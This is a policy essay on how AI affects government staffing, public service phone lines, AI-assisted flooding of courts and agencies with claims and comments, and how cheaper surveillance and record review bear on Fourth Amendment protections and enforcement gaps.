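The agency's other main job, processing returns, went well in 2026. Taxpayers filed about 98 percent of returns electronically, and software handled most of them from beginning to end. But taxpayers who needed to speak to an employee had trouble reaching one by phone. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026), from an independent office inside the IRS, found that staff answered 31 percent of calls to the line for people who cannot pay their full bill, after an average wait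 of 45 minutes. They answered 19 percent of calls to the line for people whose returns the IRS had stopped on suspicion of identity theft.

Part of this was deliberate. The same employees answer phones and work through letters, and in 2026 managers put more of them on letters. They had some reason to, because when the IRS aimed for very short waits in 2023, phone staff spent up to 34 percent of their time waiting for a call. But Chen (2026), in *The Trump administration’s IRS cuts undermined filing season performance*, finds that the stock of returns and letters needing manual work still grew by 17 percent compared with the 2025 season.

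### Social Security's telephones

Social Security made the opposite choice and moved staff to the phones. The agency reports that callers to its national number waited an average of 5.6 minutes in fiscal year 2026, down from 28 minutes two years earlier, and credits a "digital-first strategy" (*Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026).

The average is accurate but easy to misread, because callers who face a long wait can ask for a callback, and the agency counts their wait as zero. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, reports that the official figure for September 2025 was 7 minutes, while people who held waited 19 minutes and people who chose a callback waited just over an hour. The audit also found that all of these waits had shortened considerably since January.

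AI took on some of the work. A new phone system, in use since August 2024, includes a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal year 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025, while total callers served rose from about 41 million to 68 million. Subtracting the automated calls leaves roughly 38 million that employees handled in 2024 and 33 million in 2025. Automation therefore handled about 31 million more calls, but staff handled only about 5 million fewer.

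Most of the growth was therefore extra service, some of it to people who would previously have gotten a busy signal or hung up. Part of the growth came from a new law that affected 3.2 million beneficiaries and prompted many calls. The estimate is rough because the auditors did not check the 2024 data and the agency overcounted automated calls until April 2025. No one knows how many callers got what they needed from the chatbot, because the agency's after-call survey goes only to people who spoke with an employee.

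The improvement in July 2025 owed a lot to extra staff on the phones. That month the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the national number, and the official wait fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5. Those employees could not serve visitors or process claims while answering phones. *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, from the left-leaning think tank CBPP, cites press reports of 12 million unfinished transactions in local offices. It also reports that the number of people waiting for a disability appeal hearing rose by more than 73,000, to nearly 344,000, as the agency lost 13 percent of its judges. However, first decisions on disability claims came 40 days sooner on average, and the agency says visitors to its offices wait less.

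### Cuts that came before the software

Social Security's chatbot is the best American example of AI replacing staff work, because it was running before the cuts began. But it did not determine who left, since more than 1,100 of the departing employees were technology specialists, who keep such systems working.

The IRS clearly cut staff before automation had reduced its need for them. It started hiring again in August 2025, seven months after the departures began. For the 2026 filing season, it also assigned 1,173 employees from other divisions to taxpayer service against their wishes. More than half came from senior grades, and Chen reports that hundreds failed their first certification exams. A project to digitize paper returns, which might have reduced the need for staff, was behind schedule. The technology division had lost 29 percent of its people and did not finish critical system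 updates until mid-February, after the season had opened.

The IRS chief now promotes an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). The agency hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, roughly replacing those who left. If AI had already made those workers unnecessary, the agency would have had little reason to replace them.

The Transportation Department followed a similar order. It had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys. Most of that loss occurred in 2025, and the Gemini demonstration came in December of that year. The department has not shown that it produces more rules, or better ones, than it did before those employees left.

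An analysis found that agencies across the government had refilled 20,600 of the posts that people left under the paid-leave offers (covered in Newhouse 2026, *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*). The federal personnel office disputed the findings and pointed out that about 85 percent of those who left had not been replaced. Leaving a post empty reduces payroll, but that counts as a saving from AI only if the work still gets done.

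### Britain and Australia count the minutes

Britain tested the software before planning large cuts. In late 2024 the government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, for three months. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the Government Digital Service's report, found an average reported saving of 26 minutes a day per user. Users estimated this themselves in a survey, and the trial did not measure whether they produced more.

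Saving 26 minutes a day frees about 6 percent of an employee's working time. Across some 516,000 full-time posts, that would equal the work of about 30,000 people. But it takes 17 employees to save one full working day, and those 17 may work in different teams and do different jobs. Cutting posts would therefore require reorganizing the work, which nobody tried in the trial.

The Department for Business and Trade studied its own 1,000 Copilot licenses more closely, using diaries, interviews and observed tasks. Its 2025 evaluation found that people with Copilot summarized reports and wrote emails somewhat faster and better than people without it. They made slides faster but worse, and analyzed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. Both trials used 2024 software, and newer models are much better at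 spreadsheets, so the result is better evidence of how hard it is to turn saved time into output than of what AI can do now.

The British government has nevertheless planned for savings. In March 2025 the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, said she was confident of cutting 10,000 civil service jobs. June's spending plans reduced departments' administrative budgets by 16 percent in real terms by 2029–30. The same government is paying for 5,500 more tax compliance staff, so it plans to spend less on administration and do more enforcement, much of it with human staff. The savings are targets, and AI is only one of the ways departments are supposed to meet them.

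Australia ran its trial earlier, from January to June 2024, with more than 7,600 staff in about 60 agencies. In the evaluation, 69 percent of those surveyed said Copilot made them faster, 61 percent said it improved their work, and about 40 percent said they had moved time to more valuable tasks. Moving time in this way is the third use of a saving, doing the job better, though the evidence is again only the users' own reports. The Australian public service grew from about 185,000 people in mid-2024 to nearly 200,000 a year later, partly because the government was replacing contractors with its own employees.

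### Will automation shrink the state?

In a post written around 2013, the political scientist Patrick Dunleavy and his co-author Carrera argued that governments were beginning to replace labor with equipment and software, as factories had done. They predicted that public employment in rich countries would "begin to shrink appreciably", and thought this could also relieve an old problem in public finance.

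That problem is Baumol's effect, named after the economist William Baumol. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker makes far more shirts. Musicians' pay has to keep up with factory pay, or they would take other jobs, so a concert becomes more expensive compared with a shirt. The same applies to a benefits officer who decides as many cases a day as 30 years ago. If wages follow private productivity, which grows at a yearly rate g, and government productivity grows at h, then after t years the relative cost of a public service has changed by a factor of

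((1 + g) / (1 + h))^t.

If productivity grows 2 percent a year in private firms and not at all in government, the relative cost of government services doubles in 35 years. If government productivity grows 1 percent a year instead, the relative cost rises by only 41 percent over the same period. But AI also makes private firms more productive. If it raised annual growth to 4 percent in private firms and 2 percent in government, the relative cost would still almost double. AI therefore eases Baumol's effect only if it narrows the gap between the two growth rates.

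Dunleavy and Carrera's main example is British customs. From the 1990s it processed import and export papers digitally and chose which containers to open by risk instead of opening every nth one. Trade grew for most of a decade while the number of staff hardly changed. This is good evidence that a government office can become more productive, but customs used the gain to handle more trade rather than cut staff. Dunleavy and Carrera thought large gains were also possible in services that depend on personal contact, such as health care, if governments introduced the changes carefully.

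Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predict much slower change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI models, building useful products, and getting organizations to adopt those products and reorganize work around them, which takes time. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes have serious consequences, and they think a growing share of human work will be supervising it. Their argument is about adoption, so rapid progress in the models does not refute it.

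Others expect lower costs to lead to more activity. Chang makes this argument about legal work, and the Transportation Department's general counsel evidently hoped for the same result in rulemaking. Ascher sees an administration cutting its workforce while trying to repeal and command more than before, and warns that the next administration may have a lot to do and even fewer people to do it.

Only Dunleavy and Carrera wrote specifically about government staffing. The other two rows of this table apply more general arguments to it.

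| Forecast | Staff | Spending | Number of official actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation shrinks public employment | Fewer | Services stop getting relatively more expensive | As many or more, with fewer people |
| Slow adoption | Little change for years, with more people supervising AI | Little change | Slow growth |
| Cheaper action brings more | Depends on how much checking each action needs | Higher if demand responds strongly | Many more |

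American government employment fell, as Dunleavy and Carrera forecast, but it fell because the administration wanted fewer staff, which is not the reason they gave. The number of audits fell too. The best evidence for their forecast is the processing of tax returns, where decades of electronic filing let a much smaller staff handle about 140 million returns in 2026.

The IRS's late updates and Britain's spreadsheets are consistent with slow adoption. Social Security's chatbot fits less well, since automated calls grew almost tenfold within a year of the agency introducing a new phone system. But answering common questions is an easy case for automation, because a wrong answer does not take away a benefit, although it may send someone to the wrong form.

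The third forecast is most accurate where an extra action takes almost no staff time, such as answering a question by chatbot or sending a notice to someone who has not filed. It fails for audits, which still need staff to carry them out, even though there may be demand for more enforcement. Neither pattern has visibly changed total federal spending so far.

A harder test is under way at the Department of Veterans Affairs. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) reports that about 2,600 of the examiners who decide veterans' disability claims have left since January 2025, and that the department hired six in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about 1,000 in the same months of a usual year. If the department keeps deciding claims as quickly and accurately without replacing them, that would be much stronger evidence for Dunleavy and Carrera's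 view than the cuts themselves. Longer queues or more successful appeals would suggest that the department still needed the examiners who left.

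## Requests, comments and appeals written with AI

Applicants can use the same cheap AI labor as the state, so the examiners who remain at the Department of Veterans Affairs may get more and longer claims. Anyone with a chatbot can produce a competent-looking appeal, information request or comment on a proposed rule in minutes. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites research that found about 1 percent of requests to Google's Gemini ask for help with government business. The paper defines agentic flooding as an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service that is large enough to strain it.

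### What it costs to deal with an office

Researchers divide the burden of dealing with government into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a benefit exists, whether one qualifies and what the rules mean. A chatbot can explain the rules in plain language and compare them with a person's circumstances. Compliance costs here are the work of completing forms, gathering documents, meeting deadlines and writing legal prose. AI already writes the prose, and agents that can use websites could file the forms and track the deadlines. Psychological costs are the stress of explaining a case again to each new official, waiting without news and being refused. Software that stores the whole case history and drafts each reply could spare people some of this stress.

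A simple model shows why lower costs bring in more requests. A person files a claim when

p × B > c,

where p is the chance of success, B the benefit and c the cost of filing. Suppose a German jobcentre, which pays basic income support, withholds €300, and the claimant has a one-in-four chance of getting it back. The claim is worth €75 on average. If writing it takes a day that the claimant values at €100, it isn't worth filing. If AI cuts that cost to €10, it is. The lowest chance of success at which filing makes sense falls from one in three to one in thirty, so cheaper writing should bring in sound claims for small sums along with many weak ones.

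People are less calculating than this, but they do make more requests when making them is easier. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 percent.

### Eighty-four possible cases

Schmitz and colleagues used language models with web search to look for public services flooded by AI-assisted requests in 13 areas of government in 12 countries. The models identified 2,288 candidate services. To enter the dataset, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to produce, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source attributing the change to AI. After a person checked them, 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions remained. In 87 percent of these, people used AI to generate text and did the rest by hand. Requests became more complex in 90 percent of the cases and more numerous in 60 percent, and half of the cases showed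 both changes.

The dataset cannot show how common flooding is or how much of any rise AI caused. Only 25 cases have yearly volume figures, and some increases began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Schmitz and colleagues answer that many officials in different countries would all have to be wrong about AI in their own services. But the officials could be making the same mistake, since they read the same news about AI, and an understaffed agency may prefer to blame chatbots for its backlog. The share of cases involving generated text may also be large partly because officials can recognize a letter full of invented court rulings, while a web form completed by software looks like any other.

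Governments responded explicitly in just over half the cases. They added friction, such as fees or limits on access, in 14 cases and adopted AI tools in 21. Most of these tools handle a single step, such as detecting fake medical certificates in claims for Brazil's disability benefit. The strain has been moderate so far, but Schmitz and colleagues expect friction to become a common response because an agency can raise a fee during a surge, whereas redesigning a service can take years.

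### Urgent cases in German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance. Claimants need no lawyer and rarely pay anything, so writing a claim was one of the main obstacles to suing.

Schmitz and colleagues report that some of these courts attribute a 55 percent rise in caseload in 2025 largely to AI-written claims. The courts' statistics suggest that only urgent applications rose that steeply. In these, a judge makes a provisional decision within weeks or months so that the claimant does not suffer irreversible harm while the main case continues. The difference is clear in Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the yearly report of that city's social court, and in a national survey by a judges' magazine, reported in the Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026). Sell's *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (2026) gives 2026 figures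 on jobcentre cases from three groups that support claimants.

| | Ordinary lawsuits | Urgent applications |
|---|---|---|
| Duisburg, 2025 | +10% | +53% |
| National survey, 2025 | +10% | +47% |
| Cases against jobcentres, January to July 2026 | +19% | +125% |

Urgent applications made up a tenth of Duisburg's new cases, so its total intake rose by only 13.4 percent. Lawsuits before the social courts of North Rhine-Westphalia, Duisburg's state, were still a quarter below their 2018 peak, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

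Nobody counts AI-written filings. The Duisburg court infers AI's role from the many applicants without lawyers and from very long submissions, some of which cite rulings that do not exist. It thinks people turn to AI because they struggle with German or cannot find a specialist lawyer. Germany has about 1,600 specialist lawyers in social law and 11,300 in employment law, according to a parliamentary question in the Bundestag (2026). Judges quoted in Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) believe that people without lawyers use AI for a considerable share of filings about basic income support, and that AI plays a smaller role in areas such as pensions.

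Officials may also have given people more to contest. Duisburg had many urgent cases about daycare assistants after a regional authority changed how it approved them. The claimants' groups say jobcentres have become harsher, and taz (2026) describes a stricter benefit that has replaced the old basic income. Such changes could increase urgent applications even without AI, but they would not explain the invented rulings.

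Many of the challenges are justified. About a third of the lawsuits against jobcentres that ended in 2025 led to at least a partial correction, and officials' errors or omissions were decisive in 51 percent of successful objections. If AI had brought in mostly hopeless claims, success rates should have dropped sharply. In Saxony, claimants' success rate in cases decided by judges fell only slightly, from 23.4 percent in 2024 to 21.2 percent in 2025, according to Medienservice Sachsen. The rate had already been higher in 2022.

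The Duisburg court coped better than its complaints suggest. Ordinary lawsuits took 13.7 months on average, about a month less than in 2024, and urgent cases took hardly any longer than before. But the court finished fewer cases, partly because it had 6 percent less judge time, and its backlog grew by 4.4 percent.

In November 2026 the justice ministers of the German states called for measures against AI-written urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee", taz reports. Saxony's minister is considering a fee after receiving complaints about filings of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026). In the earlier example, a €50 fee would raise the total cost of filing to €60, so a claim would need at least a one in five chance of success to be worth filing, up from one in thirty. That would discourage weak claims, but it would also stop people with strong claims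 who do not have €50 that week. Refunding winners would not help them, because the fee is due at the start.

A fee also would not shorten the submissions of people who pay it. The NRV, a judges' association, suggests guided online filing with human assistance (NRV, 2026). This could get the relevant facts into a standard form without charging anyone, though the courts would first have to build the system.

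### Australia's proposed fees for information

Applying for documents from Australian federal agencies has been free since 2010, when the government abolished a A$30 fee. In September 2025 the government introduced a bill that would bring fees back, except for people asking for their own personal information. The bill would also end anonymous requests and let agencies refuse requests that would take more than 40 hours to process. The government cited a wave of AI-generated requests, while the opposition and smaller parties called the changes undemocratic.

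At the old rate, someone who used software to send 10,000 requests would owe A$300,000, and a journalist who sent 20 would owe A$600. A fee deters mass requests because AI cannot reduce it, whereas AI can now solve the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots. An identity check with a limit on requests per person would also stop the bulk sender, at no charge to the journalist, but it would rule out anonymous requests, which can protect people who fear retaliation.

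The Australian government also has a conflict of interest that the German courts do not. Its agencies hold the documents that requests might expose, so they benefit from receiving fewer requests, whether or not AI wrote them. That is a reason to ask for published evidence of how many requests are automated before accepting a fee on every request.

Schmitz and colleagues list the return of these fees among responses that appear effective, but elsewhere they describe the fees as only under consideration. They did not measure whether any response worked. Nobody has yet tested how fees affect AI-written requests in Australia.

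### People without lawyers in American federal courts

The most detailed evidence on AI and lawsuits comes from *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), which examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. People representing themselves appeared in about 11 percent of cases for almost two decades, then in 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of such cases averaged 23,210 a year through 2022 and rose to 41,490 in 2025. By May 2026, the year's count had reached 29,323, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

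The pattern of growth fits what we would expect if AI made legal writing cheaper. Almost all the growth in self-represented cases came from plaintiffs, while the number of self-represented defendants fell. It was mainly in types of cases that people often brought without a lawyer even before AI, such as civil rights suits, with very little in types such as patent disputes. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year before 2023. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, so many of the new plaintiffs probably would not have sued otherwise. They sued despite a $405 filing fee, which is some evidence that a moderate fee would not stop a surge, though courts can waive the fee for people who cannot pay.

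Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers and probably underrepresents self-represented plaintiffs, so it does not show what share of those plaintiffs use AI.

Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) offers other explanations, including rising household debt and the retreat of federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf, and notes that AI detectors can be unreliable. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that self-represented filings also rose by nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013, during and after an earlier recession.

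Debt explains the pattern poorly, because people who fall behind on payments usually get sued, which would produce more self-represented defendants rather than plaintiffs. The recent rise is also several times larger than the one after 2007. The retreat of federal enforcement may have contributed in 2025, but the share had already climbed in 2024. The detector flagged only one of the older complaints, which suggests that it seldom mistakes human legal writing for AI. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined about 2.8 million filings and found a similar rise among self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.3 to 16.9 percent, which remained after adjusting for trends and other factors. Because it covers the same courts, it checks the method more than it independently confirms the result. AI is the most likely main cause, though nobody yet knows how much of the rise it explains.

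Self-represented cases ended much as they had before AI tools spread. Among those that finished within 180 days, judges dismissed about 63 percent, compared with 60 percent before. Settlements rose from 20 to 23 percent, and litigants without lawyers still won outright less than 1 percent of the time. Cases took no longer to finish, but by the second quarter of 2025, a self-represented case generated 38 percent more docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded steps) in its first 180 days than before AI. Because there were also more cases, total docket entries per court rose 158 percent.

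In Vermont, people used AI to make the government act. Self-represented filings there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal year 2024. Nearly all came from immigrants asking a judge to order officials to decide their delayed applications. They shared instructions online, and one applicant had Microsoft Copilot draft the lawsuit and paid a lawyer $150 to check it.

Shah and Levy worry that federal agencies will face more such suits than their lawyers can answer. The evidence from Vermont supports this, but the national evidence is weaker. They classify Social Security appeals, a large group of cases against the government, among the complex types in which the self-represented share barely rose.

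### Comments on proposed rules

A court has to decide every lawsuit, but an agency has to answer only the significant comments on a rule, meaning those that, if correct, would require a change in the rule or its reasoning. It can use one paragraph to answer a thousand letters that make the same point, and it does not have to follow the majority of commenters.

Mass comments were a problem long before ChatGPT. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student who supported the rules produced 7.7 million. The millions of form letters had less legal effect than a few specific objections. The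 commission went ahead with the repeal, and in 2019 a federal court upheld most of it but ordered the commission to reconsider three issues, including public safety, which a California county and its firefighters had raised.

Older mass-comment campaigns were easy to spot because they repeated the same sentences, but AI can word each comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments on an Idaho health insurance plan. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people he tested could not tell them from human ones. He then told the government and withdrew the comments.

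Rewording a comment does not by itself give an agency more points to answer. AI could cause more difficulty by making substantive objections easy to produce. An opponent can ask a model to find every weak assumption in an economic analysis and write 50 pages on each. Most of the objections may be wrong, but agency staff have to check them before safely dismissing them. AI also helps a small foundry explain why a dust control would not fit its building, which once required a consultant. Officials learn more from the foundry's measurements than from a model's general arguments, because they could have generated those arguments themselves.

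AI summaries can remove much of the padding that AI adds to comments, but they may still miss the one comment that could decide a court case. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments in Germany and Japan had dismissed comments in batches. Japanese authorities also blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. An American agency that dismissed a batch unread would also risk missing a comment that could decide a court case.

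AI also makes mass comments weaker evidence of public concern. A thousand personal letters used to show legislators that a thousand people cared enough to write. If software can write them all, officials have a better excuse for ignoring public opinion, even when real people sent the letters. Verifying names would restore some of that information, but it would discourage comments from people who fear their employer or the government.

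### Whether citizens' AI balances the state's

AI makes writing easier for both sides, but the state still has other advantages. It often chooses whom to pursue, and it can send demands to thousands of people, each of whom must notice the letter and respond. Tribunal decisions on Robodebt covered fewer than one in a thousand of the unlawful debts, so ten times as many appeals would still have reached less than 1 percent of them. AI might help recipients more by letting them discover that they all face the same error and find a strong test case. The Vermont immigrants achieved something similar by sharing instructions.

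Court delays hurt the side that needs a decision. A person refused a benefit in Duisburg may go more than a year without the money while waiting for a judgment, which helps explain why people file urgent applications. But an American employer contesting a safety fine does not have to pay the fine or fix the hazard until the case ends. If AI adds paperwork and slows the courts, it therefore helps the employer and hurts the benefit claimant.

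Governments also control how people can reach them. They can charge fees, require identification, close an online form or repeal a rule without taking comments, as the White House told agencies to do with rules it considers unlawful. Citizens can challenge these decisions in court or at elections, but they cannot limit the number of letters an agency sends by charging it a fee.

Free chatbots are good enough for many appeals, so money matters less than it did when getting help meant hiring a lawyer. People with money can still get better models, pay someone to check the output and hire a lawyer for the hearing. Chang expects large companies and well-off people to gain first, while people without internet access and those who speak little English may fall further behind. Duisburg is a partial counterexample, since some claimants there use AI because they struggle with German. Chang is more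 hopeful about legal aid offices, which turn away about half of the people who ask for help. If AI cut the labor cost of defending a tenant by 80 percent, an office could take five cases for what one costs now.

The history of word processing supports Chang's view that making legal work cheaper increases the total amount of it. Documents became longer when revising them became easier. American appeals courts limited briefs to 50 pages when most lawyers used typewriters, but computers let lawyers fit so much more on a page that a 1998 revision of the rules described the limit as "virtually meaningless".

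The federal courts now show the same kind of growth. Cases with lawyers had 23 percent more docket entries in their first 180 days than before AI, and self-represented cases had 38 percent more, though the outcomes of self-represented cases hardly changed. Some of the extra work gives people a hearing they would not otherwise have had, while some only answers the other side's extra work. A longer dispute may be worth the expense for a private company, but an agency with a fixed legal budget has to take the hours from another case unless it also uses AI to write its replies.

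## High enforcement costs and reluctant officials as limits on state power

When an agency has to take hours from one case to work on another, it leaves some people alone. If a state action costs too much to take often, people have practical protection from it even if the law allows it. Cheaper administrative labor can remove this protection without any change in the law. States have also needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people have refused.

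### What it cost to follow a car

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The majority relied on the officers' physical interference with the car, while Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, focused on the cost of surveillance. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Watching a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents and several vehicles, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case.

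The legal scholar Harry Surden argued in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) that physical and technical obstacles can protect people much as a right does, even when no law grants one, by making some intrusions expensive. When technology removes such an obstacle, lawmakers can replace it with a legal one. In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), Orin Kerr argued that judges already do something similar, tightening limits on the police when a new tool gives them more power and loosening those limits when it helps criminals.

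Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, proposed a number for how large a fall in cost should matter to a court. They estimated what it would cost federal agents to track a suspect, counting each agent's time at $50 an hour.

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost of 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars with one agent each | $275 | $184,800 |
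| One car following a radio beeper | $105–113 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $0.36–10 | $240 |
| Phone company's location data, cheapest carrier | $0.04–1.25 | $30 |

The GPS device costs $240 whether it runs for a day or four weeks, because agents pay a monthly fee of about $40 and spend four hours installing and removing it. Soltani's *The Cost of Surveillance* says GPS is 28 times cheaper than assigning officers. That matches the figures for a single day, but over 28 days the car team costs 770 times as much as the device.

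Under their rule, a technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the police would have spent without it. The beeper costs about 40 percent as much as the car team, so the rule allows it, as the Supreme Court did in 1983 for a car on public roads. GPS costs less than a tenth as much as the beeper, even over one day, so the rule treats it as a violation.

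Bankston and Soltani admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary, and they expect critics to complain that the rule punishes the police for being efficient. They answer that efficiency is welcome, but a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits. The choice of baseline is a harder problem. They compare a new technique with the previous generation of technology, so two successive fivefold drops in cost would make surveillance 25 times cheaper without triggering the rule. AI prices fall almost continuously, so judges would have to decide where one generation ends and the next begins.

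### Reading what the trackers collect

These estimates cover the cost of collecting locations but not of reviewing them. Review adds little for a car team, since the agents see where the suspect goes, but with a GPS device it can become most of the expense. If an analyst paid $50 an hour needs an hour to go through each day of records and write down what matters, reviewing 28 days costs $1,400, nearly six times the cost of the tracking.

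One position every two minutes comes to 720 a day, or 20,160 in four weeks. If AI did the reading, asking it a separate question about each position would cost about $8 at 0.04 cents a question, the lower of the two prices Epoch AI reported.

| Source of the records | Total cost if a person reads | Total cost if AI reads | How many times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS device | $1,640 | $248 | 6.6 |
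| Cheapest phone carrier | $1,430 | $38 | 38 |
| Records the agency already holds | $1,400 | $8 | 175 |

AI makes the biggest difference where the state has already collected the information. If an agent spent two hours checking the AI's summary, the last figure would drop to about 13, still above the threshold of ten.

The same cost calculation applies to bank statements, benefit files and seized emails. Until recently, an agency could hold millions of pages that nobody would read, and the people described in them were fairly safe. A human analyst also reads a file with one case in mind. Once AI can read the files for a few dollars, an official can search everyone's records at once to answer a new question, such as who visited a certain clinic or union office last spring.

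### What courts have protected since Jones

The Supreme Court has used Alito's reasoning about cost but has not adopted a numerical test. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company. Alito dissented, but the majority quoted his remark that long surveillance used to be "difficult and costly".

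The next major case began with a bank robbery in Virginia. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were near a place at a certain time. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users within 150 meters of the bank. The officers narrowed these to nine and then to three, and Google supplied the three names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom a grand jury later charged with the robbery. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

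On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining even two hours of location data is a search. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* explains that Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result because he considered the records Chatrie's property. Kagan stressed that the police could reconstruct anyone's movements afterward with almost no effort. She refused to exempt short periods, which takes the protection further than Alito had in *Jones*, where he accepted short-term monitoring on public streets. Alito dissented again. He called the ruling an advisory opinion about an obsolete procedure, since the police had relied on a warrant in good faith and Chatrie was therefore almost certain to lose anyway.

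*Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) supported the government. Kerr, the leading theorist of restoring the balance, was therefore on the losing side, along with the justice who wrote about practical protection. People who agree that courts should preserve an old balance of power can still disagree about what that balance was.

The ruling also leaves open whether the warrant was valid, a question the Court sent back to the appeals court. In 2024 another appeals court had called geofence warrants unconstitutional, describing them as "modern-day general warrants," according to Brookings' *Supreme Court weighs constitutionality of geofence warrants*. Under decisions from the 1970s, the Fourth Amendment still largely does not protect bank records and dialed phone numbers, and Gorsuch asked why location records should be different. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the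 Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, warns that without legislation the decision may be a high point for digital privacy rather than a minimum.

With AI, the most important gap in constitutional protection concerns records the government already has, because they become cheaper to read. Courts have mostly asked how officials obtained information and have seldom treated a later analysis of lawfully held files as another search, so protection is strongest when information is collected.

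### The case for leaving some violations unpunished

Cheap detection also affects people who have no secret to protect. In *Falling Short in the Data Age*, Oei and Ring (2019) use the term "fall-short spaces" for the informal room people have to break rules without consequences. These spaces exist because officials lack information or money, or because of politics or luck, and they come on top of any leniency written into the law. Their example is someone who steals a pumpkin from a neighbor's porch. The police may never find out, or an officer may lecture the thief instead of making an arrest. A street camera makes the police more likely to learn of the theft, and if the public can see the footage, the officer has a harder time justifying a lecture.

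Legislators often write laws expecting the state to punish few violations. As Becker's model implies, penalties set on that assumption become too heavy once detection is likely. Legislators may also write a broad ban and trust the police to use it sensibly. Fully enforcing either kind of law produces results that legislators did not intend, even though the text is the same.

The legal scholar Thomas argues that a state has a duty not to enforce its laws to the maximum, even if it could afford to. One of his reasons is that people sometimes need to break a law to find out whether it is a good one. Americans who used marijuana, or knew people who did, could judge for themselves whether the ban made sense. Gay couples lived together while sodomy was still illegal, and their neighbors' attitudes changed. Strict enforcement would have kept these people in hiding or in prison.

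Thomas also thinks constant enforcement is self-defeating. Most people obey laws mainly because they think the conduct the laws forbid is wrong or dangerous, and a state that keeps threatening them can weaken those motives. Such a state also treats all its citizens as potential criminals. A Los Angeles police program that used data from Palantir contacted some of its targets, directly or through friends and family, more than thirty times a week.

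Thomas thinks full enforcement would be oppressive even if the state first repealed its bad laws. His example is an imagined "Core City" that has only a few laws, against acts such as murder and robbery, and enforces them to the maximum. He argues that catching every thief there would mean watching everybody, and he prefers a society with more laws that it enforces less fully. He concedes that his objections have little force against full enforcement of the law on murder.

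The case for incomplete enforcement is strongest where catching more violators requires more surveillance of private life. It is weaker for tax matching, which doesn't require watching the taxpayer, and weaker still when the violation hurts someone else. For example, a brick company that exceeds the silica limit is endangering its workers, not experimenting with a new way of living, so the workers don't benefit from a shortage of inspectors.

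### Who benefits from the gaps

Gaps in enforcement do not help everyone equally, and leniency in one neighborhood can amount to favoritism when another is policed more strictly. Thomas acknowledges that young Black men are convicted of drug crimes out of proportion to their drug use, and that attitudes to drugs have changed most among college-educated white people, who could break the law with the least risk. In Ferguson, Missouri, federal investigators found that the police enforced jaywalking rules far more heavily against Black residents.

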